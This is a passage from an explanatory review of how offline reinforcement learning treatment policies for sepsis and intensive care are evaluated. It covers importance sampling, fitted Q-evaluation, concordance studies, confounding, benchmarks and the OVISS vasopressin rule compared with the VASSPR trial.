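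The remaining patients, whose treatment matched the learned policy, also had unusually short stays. They averaged 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for all patients, because a shorter stay gives clinicians fewer chances to disagree with the policy. Good estimated results on these patients therefore hardly test the policy on long and complicated illness.

The dispute over the AI Clinician showed the extreme case, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors. Only the healthiest patients have treatment that matches this policy. In one weighted estimate by Gottesman and colleagues, it appeared to outperform the clinicians, the learned policy and random choice. Matsson and Johansson found much the same with a replica of the AI Clinician, which seemed better than the clinicians but worse than giving no drugs.

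A common remedy is to soften the policy. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual form, which gives the recommended action a probability of 1 − *ε* and divides *ε* equally among the others. *ε* is often 0.01, so with 25 possible actions, each of the others gets about 0.0004. A patient whose treatment departs from the policy once then gets about 1/2,400 of the weight of an otherwise identical patient whose treatment always matched. Softening therefore adds very little information if any patient's treatment matches fully. If none does, the patients with the fewest departures determine almost all of the estimate.

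A policy that spreads its recommendations over several reasonable treatments keeps more patients in the calculation. Gottesman and colleagues favour such policies, partly because they leave the final choice to the doctor. But like the cautious learning methods, these policies have less room to improve on ordinary practice.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the product of ratios by estimating the value of each treatment one step at a time. It starts with any guess *Q*₀ and repeatedly fits a new function to the records:

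*Q*ₖ₊₁ = the function *f* that minimises Σ [ *r* + *γ* Σ_b *π*(*b* | *s*′) *Q*ₖ(*s*′, *b*) − *f*(*s*, *a*) ]²

The sum outside the brackets covers all the recorded steps. The policy's value is then the average of Σ_a *π*(*a* | *s*₁) *Q*(*s*₁, *a*) over the patients' first states *s*₁.

Fitted Q-evaluation uses a formula like the one for learning a policy, but with the value of the action the tested policy would take next instead of the highest value available. Suppose a patient improves after norepinephrine, and in her new state continuing the drug has an estimated value of 75 and stopping it 60. If the tested policy would stop the drug, fitted Q-evaluation passes back 0.99 × 60 = 59.4, whereas a program still learning a policy would pass back 0.99 × 75 = 74.3.

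The fit uses every recorded step, including steps from patients whose later care departed from the policy, so its estimates vary much less than those from importance sampling. But the method also needs a value for whatever the policy would do next. If no similar patient received that treatment, the value is extrapolated, and the output doesn't identify it as a guess. The method also needs the records to be in the right order, and the diabetes simulation showed that wide time bins can disrupt that order.

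Tang and Wiens compared four evaluation methods on a simulated sepsis task and found that fitted Q-evaluation ranked policies best. According to *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, its rank correlation in their study was 0.89, where 1 is a perfect order, compared with less than 0.3 for the Q-values that the programs learned in training. Those Q-values are a poor guide because the program chose its actions for their high Q-values. However, a method can rank policies correctly and still get their values wrong, and claims that a policy beats clinicians depend on the values.

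Fitted Q-evaluation is also slow because it must be fitted separately for each policy, whereas importance sampling can reuse one model of the clinicians' decisions. Tang and Wiens suggest discarding weak candidates with a faster method, then using fitted Q-evaluation to choose among the rest.

Another approach builds a model of how patients respond and simulates the policy in it. This gave Gottesman and colleagues a value of about 70 for their learned policy. They discounted by 5% per step, so a patient who survives an average stay of 13 steps contributes 100 × 0.95¹³, or about 51. A value of 70 would require that nobody dies and that stays shrink to about seven steps. Doubly robust methods combine such a model with importance weights. Their estimates vary less than those from weights alone, but they keep some of the model's upward bias. In the same study, the learned policy looked better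 than the clinicians on a doubly robust estimate, but not on an estimate using weights alone.

Comparing estimators can reveal problems that don't show up with only one. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management* (Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha, 2026) reports that its policy scored higher than clinicians on all three estimators used.

| Estimator | Learned policy | Clinicians |
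|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | 9.18 | 8.60 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 18.42 | 17.76 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 17.80 | 17.50 |

The clinicians' value is the average return in the records, so it should not depend on the estimator. If the three figures in their column are on the same scale, at least one method misestimates that value by a factor of two, and the differences of 0.3 to 0.7 between the columns are far too small to interpret.

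Expected returns are hard to convert into survival rates. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, a study of steroid treatment, sorted patients into 20 groups by expected return and compared each group's return with its actual survival. Patients with a higher expected return usually survive more often, but mainly because they were healthier to begin with. The curve relating return to survival may therefore be accurate across patients and still be a poor guide to how survival would change if the same patients received different treatment.

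### Comparing patients whose care resembled the advice

A concordance comparison is the easiest of these tests to explain to a doctor. For each patient, researchers calculate how often the recorded treatment matched the policy's advice:

*c*ᵢ = matching steps / all steps

Researchers then subtract the average outcome of patients with low agreement from that of patients with high agreement. In the weighted form, they weight each patient in proportion to 1/*P*(group | measured characteristics), which makes the two groups similar in those characteristics.

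VentPilot, a program that recommends ventilator settings, shows what such a comparison can offer. Lee and colleagues published it in the *Journal of Intensive Care* on 1 October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), a commentary by Azra Bihorac, the program learned from the records of 3,002 adults and from the preferences of intensive care doctors. The team then tested it on the records of 283 other patients at Seoul National University Hospital and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic. Patients whose care more closely resembled its advice had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic. (Ventilator-free days are days alive and off the ventilator within a fixed period, usually 28 days.)

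An association that is found again at a hospital on another continent is unlikely to be peculiar to one unit's records. But nobody had assigned these patients to treatment that followed VentPilot's advice or departed from it, and their doctors never saw the advice. Bihorac, whose own group works on such methods, points out that treatment may have matched the advice more often in patients who were easier to manage.

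A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. A policy always recommends gentle ventilator settings, but the settings make no difference to outcomes. Of 100 mildly ill patients, 80 receive gentle settings, and all 100 have 22 ventilator-free days. Of 100 severely ill patients, 30 receive gentle settings, and all 100 have 10 ventilator-free days. Patients whose care matched the policy average 18.7 ventilator-free days and the others 12.7, so the policy appears to add six days even though it has no effect. Weighting the patients to correct for severity brings both averages to 16, but this requires records that show who was severely ill. The six-day difference remains if only the doctors could tell.

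Measuring agreement over a whole stay has another weakness, which weighting by the patient's condition at the start does not fix. If a patient deteriorates on the second day, her treatment will change from then on and may agree less with the policy. Her poor outcome then makes departing from the policy's advice look harmful, even though the deterioration came first.

VentPilot's developers also used fitted Q-evaluation, which scored the program higher than the clinicians. The scores are in units of the study's reward, so they are not the source of the 5.0-day figure and do not confirm it. The developers acknowledge the limits of retrospective data and call for further clinical evaluation.

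Older sepsis studies often showed concordance by plotting mortality against the difference between the recommended and the actual dose. Policies that ignore the patient's condition can also produce the U shape that seems to show good advice, with mortality lowest where the difference is zero. Gottesman and colleagues found U shapes for their learned policy, for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable.

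The cause is the uneven spread of doses. In the eight-dose example used earlier for the action grid, the typical doses in the lower three levels were 0.04, 0.10 and 0.23 micrograms per kilogram per minute, while one patient received 1.50. If a policy recommends any of those three levels for that patient, its dose differs from the one given by between 1.27 and 1.46. The horizontal axis therefore mostly shows how much drug the patient received, and patients who receive high doses are the most likely to die. Researchers could guard against this in any concordance study by repeating the comparison with a random policy and a no-treatment policy.

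### One hidden cause misleads every test

All three tests assume that the state includes everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems. The invented example of mottled skin, in the section on inherited errors, shows what happens when this assumption is false.

If norepinephrine were withheld from all 100 patients, 74 would survive, 12 fewer than the 86 who survive under the doctor's choices. Three evaluation methods would still favour this policy. Importance sampling uses only the 60 patients whom the doctor left untreated, and estimates 90% survival. Fitted Q-evaluation gives the same estimate, because 90% is the recorded survival rate for untreated patients in this state. In the concordance comparison, survival is 10 percentage points higher among patients whose treatment matched the policy than among the rest.

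### Choosing the best of many

Researchers usually train several policies, using different settings and random starts, and keep the one with the highest estimated value. That estimate is too high on average, because picking the highest estimate favors policies whose value was overestimated.

Suppose 500 policies are equally good and the estimate of each policy's value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of *σ*. On average, the highest estimate will be about 3*σ* above the true value. With *σ* = 5 on the scale from −100 to +100, this is 15 points, or 7.5 percentage points of survival if we ignore discounting.

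Choosing the policy with the highest estimate also favours policies that are hard to test with the available data. If 250 policies have a true value of 60 and a standard error of 2, the best estimate among them will be about 66. If another 250 have a true value of 55 but a standard error of 10, because fewer patients match them, the best estimate will be about 83. The researcher will almost certainly choose a policy from the second, worse group and report a value about 28 points too high.

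The AI Clinician was chosen from 500 candidates because it scored highest on reserved MIMIC-III patients. According to Matsson and Johansson, each candidate had its own random division of the data, so the test groups only partly overlapped and their errors were far from identical. Choosing the highest score therefore inflated the AI Clinician's result on those patients. The eRI patients played no part in the choice, so the score on them avoids this problem, but it still depends on few matching patients and on how well the state describes them.

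The remedy, as in other machine learning, is to train on one group of patients, choose among the candidate policies on a second, and make a single final estimate on a third. This leaves less data for each step, and sepsis studies have little to spare. With 17,083 patients, a final test group of 20% has about 3,400. If the share of patients who contribute to the estimate is as low as in the study by Gottesman and colleagues, the estimate would use about 22 of them.

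### Small choices and different policies

Even a reliable estimate describes only one of the many policies the same records could have produced. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues tested how much a sepsis policy depends on choices that researchers make with little thought. They trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values, on 7,956 MIMIC-III patients with the usual 25 actions. Their starting version used one-hour steps, a summary of the patient's history that included past treatments, and a reward based on short-term changes in the predicted risk of death. They then changed one or two of these choices at a time.

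The table shows how often each version recommended no vasopressor and how often it recommended the highest dose level. LSTM and GRU are similar types of network that summarise a patient's history.

| Version | No vasopressor | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, one-hour steps | 84% | 4% |
| Starting version (LSTM) | 40% | 16% |
| The same with other random starts | 27–48% | 8–23% |
| GRU instead of LSTM | 23% | 17% |
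| LSTM without past treatments | 0% | 13% |
| GRU without past treatments | 1% | 60% |
| Clinicians, four-hour steps | 74% | 7% |
| LSTM, four-hour steps | 29% | 14% |

Only one of these differences has a clear medical explanation. If the state leaves out past treatments, the program cannot learn that a patient has already had too much treatment, so giving more looks better than it is. Lu and colleagues describe the resulting advice, a vasopressor for everyone at every step, as obviously harmful. They note that three earlier sepsis programs also left out treatment history.

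The difference between LSTM and GRU is more troubling, because there is no medical reason to prefer either. Differences between random starts are worse, because nobody chooses them. Policies from different starts recommended vasopressors at different rates but had similar estimated values, so off-policy evaluation could not identify the right one.

Gottesman and colleagues found similar instability in a simpler program. They sorted patients into 100 states by clustering and repeated the process from four other random starts. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices, and agreement fell to 14% with 200 states.

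Lu and colleagues suggest looking for situations in which policies trained in many ways give the same advice. Specialists could then examine that advice and estimate its effects with more stable statistical methods. This is sensible, although policies trained on the same records can share the same confounding.

### A gain that came from the reward

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* examines the cause of an apparent benefit. It uses a South Korean stroke registry of 129,033 patients, though the main analysis covers the 44,894 admitted from 2018 onwards. The program chose among six combinations of drugs that prevent clots, with or without a statin, at two points in the stay. The reward was based mainly on the patient's disability after three months, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (dead).

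The study tested five families of algorithms and 14 reward designs, but not every combination. None of the families showed a convincing gain over doctors on a common reward. The detailed work on rewards used only conservative Q-learning. With a standard reward, the learned policy's advantage over doctors, as estimated by fitted Q-evaluation, was 0.0069 (p = 0.048). The advantage rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002) when the reward also penalised early worsening after the stroke.

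These results would look publishable, and they passed a standard check for hidden confounding. The check calculates an E-value, which is how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. The E-value for the larger gain was about 18, which is implausibly strong. But the problem was stroke severity, which the hospitals had recorded. It affected the results through the reward, because disability after three months depends mostly on how severe the stroke was. Information from admission explained 70% of the variation in disability, leaving little that the drugs could explain.

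The study therefore replaced the final reward with the difference between a patient's actual and expected disability:

*R* = −(disability − disability predicted at admission) / 6

A prediction made at admission doesn't depend on which drugs follow, so subtracting it changes the true value of every policy by the same amount. The true difference between two fixed policies therefore stays the same. If the estimated difference shrinks, some of the original difference was probably an error in handling severity. The comparison here is imperfect because the program learned a new policy for each reward, and the standard reward had extra terms for death and good recovery.

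To find out which part of the reward was responsible, the study tested every combination of two changes (a 2 × 2 factorial design). One change corrected the final reward for expected disability, and the other corrected the penalty for early worsening in the same way. The table shows the estimated advantage over doctors. The figure marked with an asterisk is calculated from the effects the study reports.

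| | Penalty uncorrected | Penalty corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward uncorrected | +0.0101 | about +0.006* |
| Final reward corrected | −0.0065 | +0.0025 |

With both corrections, the advantage was 0.0025 and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). The total change from the top left to the bottom right is −0.0076. Correcting the final reward first lowers the estimate by 0.0167, to below zero, and then correcting the penalty raises it by 0.0090. The study reports the first step as 218.6% of the total change, calculated from unrounded values. The share exceeds 100% because the second step partly reverses the first.

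This percentage can mislead because it depends on the order of the corrections. If the penalty is corrected first, the final reward accounts for a change of only about −0.0035, a little under half of the total. The average effect of correcting the final reward, −0.0101 (p = 0.001), is a better summary. In a separate analysis of disability after one year, the advantage also fell after the correction, from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

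The correction might also remove up to 27% of any real benefit, by the study's cautious estimate. This hardly affects the conclusion, because even the uncorrected gain of 0.0101 was only 6% of the smallest difference that matters to patients. The programs' own Q-values would have been far more misleading, since they were 5 to 131 times higher than the fitted Q-evaluation results.

The size of the error may be different in sepsis, because managing three days of septic shock is very different from making two prescribing decisions after a stroke. The mechanism is probably the same, since most sepsis programs also base the reward on whether the patient dies, and death in intensive care depends heavily on how ill the patient was on arrival.

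### A benchmark with invented patients' responses

*ICU-Sepsis* seems to avoid these problems by replacing the records with a fixed simulator. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas built it from the records of about 17,000 MIMIC-III patients, largely following the AI Clinician's design, with 716 states and 25 actions. The reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, with no discounting, so a policy's value is the share of simulated patients who survive. Anyone can calculate that share exactly without access to patient data.

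The best possible policy scores 0.88, while the clinicians and a policy that picks among the 25 actions at random both score 0.78. Random dosing could not do this well in a real hospital, but it does in the simulator because of how rare actions are handled. The simulator estimates a patient's response to an action only if clinicians chose it more than 20 times in that state. Any other action gets the average effect of the common ones, so a huge dose picked at random has the effect of an ordinary treatment. Choudhary and colleagues chose this design so that any algorithm could run while being kept to treatments with enough data. They also warn against drawing medical conclusions from the benchmark.

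Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, examined how much depends on this rule. They counted 2,238 state-action pairs with enough data, about three per state. The benchmark's designers had to invent the effects of the other 15,587. The software also offers a harsher rule, under which any rare action kills the patient. This lowers the random policy's score from 0.780 to 0.008, and the clinicians' from 0.782 to 0.416.

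Neither rule is realistic, but together they give limits. No outcome is worse than death, so the harsh rule gives the lowest value a policy could have, whatever the rare actions really do. The averaging rule gives the highest value if rare actions are no better than the common ones, an assumption the team calls "no hidden benefit". Without it, the upper limit is

highest value = value under the harsh rule + *p*

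where *p* is the probability that the policy takes at least one rare action during a stay. For the clinicians *p* is 0.476, so their value could be anywhere from 0.416 to 0.892.

One policy is certainly better than another if its lowest possible value is above the other's highest. In the benchmark, a cautious policy that never takes rare actions has a value of 0.803 under any rule. A version without that restriction has a value between 0.705 and 0.802 if there is no hidden benefit, and up to 0.838 if a hidden benefit is possible. The cautious version is therefore certainly better only if we assume there is no hidden benefit.

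Alif and colleagues applied this test to 50 policies trained on each of 50 simulated datasets. Among pairs in which at least one policy took rare actions, they could rank 46.3% under the assumption and only 6.6% without it. Allowing a tenth of the largest possible hidden benefit reduced the share from 46.3% to 24.9%. The ranking of most of these pairs therefore depends on a rule written to fill gaps in the data.

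The team checked the method on another sepsis simulator whose workings they knew completely. When they used the exact effects of the common actions, none of the 152,237 settled comparisons was wrong. When they estimated those effects from limited data, as is necessary for ICU-Sepsis, about one in ten settled comparisons was wrong across their simulated tests. The limits account only for missing treatments, so the benchmark's other errors remain, including any confounding in the estimated effects of the common actions.

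A rarely used treatment may have hidden benefits. It may be rare because it is dangerous, because it is new, or because only a few doctors recognise the patients who need it.

### What a credible evaluation reports

A retrospective study should report how many policies the researchers trained and which patients' data they used to choose among them. The final estimate should come from patients whose data were not used to train the policies or choose among them. If training with a different random start or time step changes the recommended treatments, the study should report by how much, because a single estimated value will not show this.

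Every importance sampling estimate should be reported with the effective number of patients, how ill those patients were and how long they stayed. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* proposes that the effective number be at least 10% of the test group. In Gottesman and colleagues' data, it was only 4% even for the policy of always taking the clinicians' most common action, so this rule would exclude importance sampling for most deterministic sepsis policies. The threshold comes from experience with one stroke registry and nobody has validated it elsewhere, but it seems reasonable not to judge a policy when the effective number is 25 out of 3,855 patients.

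Researchers should run the same test on policies whose quality is obvious, such as never treating anyone. If that policy scores higher than the clinicians, the test cannot support a claim that the learned policy outperforms them. The estimated value of the clinicians' policy should also match their patients' actual outcomes, and the learned policy's value should correspond to a believable survival rate. Using two different kinds of estimator is better than using one, and neither should be the program's own Q-values. If the reward is a final outcome, researchers should repeat the analysis after subtracting the outcome expected at admission.

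Judging a policy requires medical as well as statistical information. A report on the policy should list the situations in which it differs most from clinicians' decisions, with the number of patients in each who received the recommended treatment, and intensive care doctors should review the list. Where too few patients received that treatment for a reliable estimate, the report should give a range of possible values instead of a single number.

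A study that meets all these conditions can still be wrong because the doctors saw something that the database doesn't record. It also doesn't show whether the program works on live data. *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)*, a study protocol for the ventilator program with 26,880 possible actions, describes a live test at four European centres. The program will receive uncleaned patient data in real time, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the settings that clinicians choose. They treat agreement as a description of current practice, not as a measure of correctness. The study can reveal missing inputs, unstable advice and recommendations that conflict with guidelines, but the protocol leaves testing for effects on patients to later trials.

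## What happened when the recommended treatments were tested in trials?

Very few learned policies have been tried on patients. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning published between 2016 and 2026. In three of them, researchers tested the policy in a prospective human trial, which follows patients from the start of treatment. Two used a simulator, and the other 45 relied entirely on old records. None of the three trials concerned intensive care. For sepsis, the best trial evidence comes from randomised trials of treatments that resemble a learned policy's advice, although those trials were not designed to test a policy.

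### The three trials of learned policies

In the trial closest to hospital drug dosing, Wang and colleagues trained a program to adjust insulin for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes (*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, 2023). They compared its doses with those of doctors, then used it to treat 16 patients. Average daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and nobody had severe hypoglycaemia. There was no control group, and glucose often falls when hospital patients receive closely supervised insulin, so the trial cannot show that the program did better than doctors would have.

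Gao and colleagues (2023) tested a learned policy for deep brain stimulation, in which an implanted device sends electrical pulses into the brain to relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. The policy adjusted the strength of the pulses in four patients during clinic visits. It controlled symptoms about as well as constant stimulation and used less energy. The third trial, by Fan and colleagues (2026), was a pilot feasibility study of a digital treatment for incontinence after prostate surgery. Such a study mainly shows whether a larger trial is practical.

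Small trials can be informative in these conditions because the result appears quickly and doctors can reverse a bad decision. With brain stimulation, researchers can switch between two settings in the same patient. But in septic shock the main outcome is death, which often occurs weeks later, and a useful trial needs thousands of patients.

### A rule for starting vasopressin

Vasopressin is a hormone that narrows blood vessels through a different mechanism from norepinephrine. Guidelines recommend adding it when norepinephrine does not raise the blood pressure enough, but they do not fix the norepinephrine dose at which to add it. According to the review *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, the usual advice is to add it at about 0.25 to 0.50 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute (µg/kg/min).

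In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) tried to learn a better rule for when to start vasopressin. They trained a model on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. For each hour, up to 120 hours after the onset of shock, the model recommends either starting vasopressin or not starting it. The reward combined death in hospital with changes in lactate, blood pressure, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose. The team then checked the rule on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and on 10,217 patients from three outside databases. The table compares the rule with clinicians in the outside data.

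| | MIMIC-IV | eICU | Pittsburgh hospitals | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 3,056 | 910 | 6,251 | 10,217 |
| Received vasopressin | 1,485 | 179 | 1,522 | 3,186 (31%) |
| Would receive it under the rule | 2,649 | 813 | 5,422 | 8,884 (87%) |
| Median norepinephrine dose at start, clinicians | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Median norepinephrine dose at start, rule | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
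| Median hours after shock onset, clinicians | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Median hours after shock onset, rule | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The rule would give vasopressin to nearly three times as many patients, and at lower norepinephrine doses, but the median starting times differ by only an hour. In the California hospitals, clinicians started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.14, which is below the rule's median elsewhere. The advice to start vasopressin at a low norepinephrine dose may therefore partly reflect the habits of clinicians at the hospitals that supplied the training data.

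Using weighted importance sampling, the rule's estimated reward was 31 points higher than the clinicians' in the validation data (95% interval 15 to 52). In the 628 California patients alone, the difference was 15 points (interval −48 to 129). The result that attracted most attention compared patients whose care matched the rule with those whose care didn't. In the outside data, the adjusted odds of death in hospital were 19% lower when care matched (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 40% of the patients whose care differed from the rule died, this would mean that about 35% of the others did, or one fewer death for every 20 patients.

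Kalimouttou and colleagues judged whether care matched the rule separately for each hour. In the hours before the rule would start vasopressin, a patient's care counted as matching if nobody had started the drug yet. Among the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the rule also recommended it, only 338 (14%) started it in the recommended hour. The odds ratio therefore reflects many hours in which nobody gave vasopressin and relatively few patients who were treated as the rule advises.

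### How well did the result stand up to its own checks?

Kalimouttou and colleagues tested their result more thoroughly than most studies in this field, and several of the checks weaken it. One was the E-value, described earlier, which measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the result away. Because death was common, the odds ratio first has to be converted to an approximate risk ratio:

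RR ≈ √(1 / 0.81) = 1.11

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) ≈ 1.46

A hidden factor that made both discordant care and death about 1.46 times as likely would be enough to explain away the estimated association. One that made both only 1.27 times as likely would be enough to raise the upper end of the interval from 0.91 to 1.

An unrecorded decision to limit treatment could be at least that strong. If a doctor withholds vasopressin for this reason when the rule recommends it, and the patient dies, the death counts against departing from the rule. Patients who recover quickly without vasopressin bias the comparison the other way, and the records don't show which effect is larger.

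The team also changed parts of the analysis, with these results:

| Version of the analysis | Odds ratio for death when care matched the rule |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.81 (0.73–0.91) |
| Hospital and ICU characteristics added, Pittsburgh data | 0.87 (0.75–1.01) |
| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 (0.79–1.11) |
| Two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps | not significant |
| Equal weight for every part of the reward | not significant |

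Kalimouttou and colleagues describe the second row as consistent with the main result, which is fair because the estimate changed only a little. The last three rows cast more doubt on that result, because they show that the link with survival depends on choices that have no clear medical reason.

Two further checks used comparisons that should show no effect. In one, the outcome was whether death fell in an odd-numbered or an even-numbered hour. The odds ratio was 1.17 (0.94 to 1.44), which is consistent with no link. But sicker patients are no more likely to die in odd hours than in even ones, so this test would miss confounding by severity.

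The other check replaced the learned rule with a rule to start vasopressin in everyone two hours after the onset of shock. Patients whose care matched this rule did no better than others (odds ratio 1.10, 0.94 to 1.30). The team took this as reassurance that the method does not find a benefit for every rule. The result also gives no sign that starting vasopressin early in every patient saves lives.

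The reward is another reason for doubt. Vasopressin raises blood pressure, which lets staff reduce norepinephrine, and the reward gave credit for both changes. It may have given credit a third time through the SOFA score, because reducing norepinephrine can lower that score. The original version assigns 4 points for norepinephrine above 0.1 µg/kg/min, 3 points for doses at or below that, and none for vasopressin. The program can therefore be rewarded for starting vasopressin even if no more patients survive, which could help explain why it recommended the drug for 87% of patients.

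Some of the other figures look odd. The odds of needing kidney replacement therapy (dialysis or a similar treatment) were 0.47 times as high when care matched the rule, with an interval of 0.46 to 0.49. Only about 1,470 patients in the outside data started it after shock began. If each patient counted once, the interval could hardly be narrower than 0.42 to 0.52, so the analysis probably treated repeated hours from one patient as separate evidence. Also, 75% of the Pittsburgh patients received mechanical ventilation, but only 9% of those in MIMIC-IV did. Differences in how the researchers extracted the data seem a more likely explanation than differences in care.

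The subgroup checks were more reassuring. The rule's recommendations and estimated benefit did not differ significantly by sex, race, or age (under 65 versus 65 and older). But the outside data included only 1,064 Black patients and grouped many patients of other backgrounds as "other or unknown", so the checks could have missed a moderate difference. Agreement with the rule made no clear difference to mortality among patients for whom the rule never recommended vasopressin, or among those whose clinicians had started it within 12 hours.

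### Reactions before the trial

Doctors and medical publications have interpreted OVISS differently. CHEST Physician's news report *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* described the lower odds of death as an effect of earlier treatment, which the study could not establish. Natalie Achamallah, an intensive care physician quoted in the report, was more careful and said that OVISS does not show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at such decisions. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* cited the study to support starting vasopressin at lower norepinephrine doses.

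*ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians who read such studies, compared OVISS with earlier trials. Pooled randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs gave a relative risk of death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04), so the guide urged caution about a much larger benefit from changing only the timing. It also found some support for the idea in the Vasopressin and Septic Shock Trial (VASST), where vasopressin seemed to help patients receiving less than 15 µg of norepinephrine per minute (0.2 µg/kg/min for someone weighing 75 kg). The evidence that these patients responded differently from the others was weak (p = 0.10).

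### The vasopressin trial

The Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic trial (VASSPR), a large trial of when to start vasopressin, enrolled its first patients in February 2024, thirteen months before OVISS appeared. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison of two strategies at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho, nine of them community hospitals. Staff add vasopressin when the total dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine under one strategy, or 0.4 µg/kg/min under the other.

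The trial randomly assigned each hospital, rather than each patient, to a strategy for the first month, and the hospital then switched strategies every month. Patients stayed in the group their hospital was in when they entered the trial. This design removes the main weakness of a concordance comparison, because a patient's condition does not affect whether the hospital is in a 0.1 or a 0.4 month.

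The trial tested the strategies within ordinary care. Doctors could order norepinephrine and vasopressin together, with an instruction for the nurse to start vasopressin at the assigned threshold and run it at a fixed 0.03 units per minute. A pop-up alert offered the order if a doctor had left it out. Doctors could still use a different threshold or no vasopressin. The trial had no exclusion criteria, so it covered almost every adult whom these hospitals treated with vasopressors for suspected or confirmed septic shock.

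The primary outcome was death from any cause within 28 days. Peltan and colleagues expected about 2,050 patients, which would have given an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%. Enrolment ran until July 2025 and reached 3,959 patients.

*JAMA* published the results in October 2026. The Europa Press report *Sepsis* says that the two groups did not differ significantly over 28 days in survival, time since leaving hospital or other measures of recovery. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, was slightly more common in the early group, but the investigators found no important effect on outcomes that matter to patients. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) also reports that earlier use did not improve mortality or other outcomes.

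Peltan concluded that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient gets worse before starting an expensive infusion. A trial of this size supports that advice in general but cannot exclude a small effect. With about 2,000 patients in each group and mortality near 30%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way, and randomising by hospital widens it slightly.

### How far does VASSPR test the learned rule?

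VASSPR compared two fixed thresholds, whereas the OVISS rule uses the patient's whole recorded state each hour. The rule's most influential inputs were the time since shock began, the SOFA score, the norepinephrine dose and lactate.

| | OVISS rule | VASSPR |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for starting vasopressin | the patient's recorded state, reassessed every hour | the dose of other vasopressors |
| Norepinephrine dose at start | median 0.20, middle half 0.08 to 0.45 | 0.1 or 0.4, unless doctors chose otherwise |
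| Compared with | what clinicians happened to do | a later threshold |
| Patients | septic shock by the Sepsis-3 criteria, already on norepinephrine | anyone given a vasopressor for suspected or confirmed septic shock |
| Main outcome | death in hospital | death within 28 days |

The second row shows why the trial's early strategy cannot be treated as equivalent to the rule. At least a quarter of the rule's starts came at doses below 0.1 and another quarter at doses above 0.4, so the rule was earlier than both strategies for some patients and later than both for others. More patients would also receive vasopressin under the rule. Peltan and colleagues expected about 70% of patients to reach a dose of 0.1 at any point, whereas the rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients in the outside data.

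A rule that fits treatment to the patient could in principle help even if neither threshold is better on average. Suppose early treatment lowers mortality by 4 percentage points in half of patients and raises it by 4 points in the other half. A trial comparing early with late treatment would find no difference, but a program that could tell the two halves apart would treat only the first half early and lower overall mortality by 2 points.

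For the OVISS estimate to be right, however, patients would have to differ more than this. Its odds ratio corresponds to a benefit of about 5 points. If timing has no effect on average, a program that perfectly identified which patients to treat early would produce that benefit only if early treatment helped half of patients by 10 points and harmed the rest by 10. No vasopressin trial has found effects that strong in opposite directions, and a program trained on confounded records is unlikely to identify the right patients perfectly.

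Kalimouttou and colleagues tested three simple rules to try to show that the details of their own rule mattered. One started vasopressin when lactate exceeded 4 mmol/L, another when norepinephrine exceeded 0.7 µg/kg/min, and the third when blood pressure was still low after 12 hours. Care that matched any of these rules was associated with significantly worse survival than clinicians' usual decisions. But all three start vasopressin only when the patient is very ill, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether the learned rule is better than a simple early threshold.

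VASSPR is stronger evidence against the simpler claim that many readers took from OVISS, that starting earlier saves lives. If the early strategy had cut the odds of death by 19% among patients who reached a dose of 0.1, their mortality would have fallen from the 40% assumed in the protocol to about 35%. Mortality across all patients would have fallen by about 3.5 points, and a trial of this size would have had roughly a two-in-three chance of finding that difference statistically significant. The chance was lower if doctors often departed from the assigned strategy. The result therefore makes such an effect less likely but doesn't rule it out.

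### Agreement with a different rule

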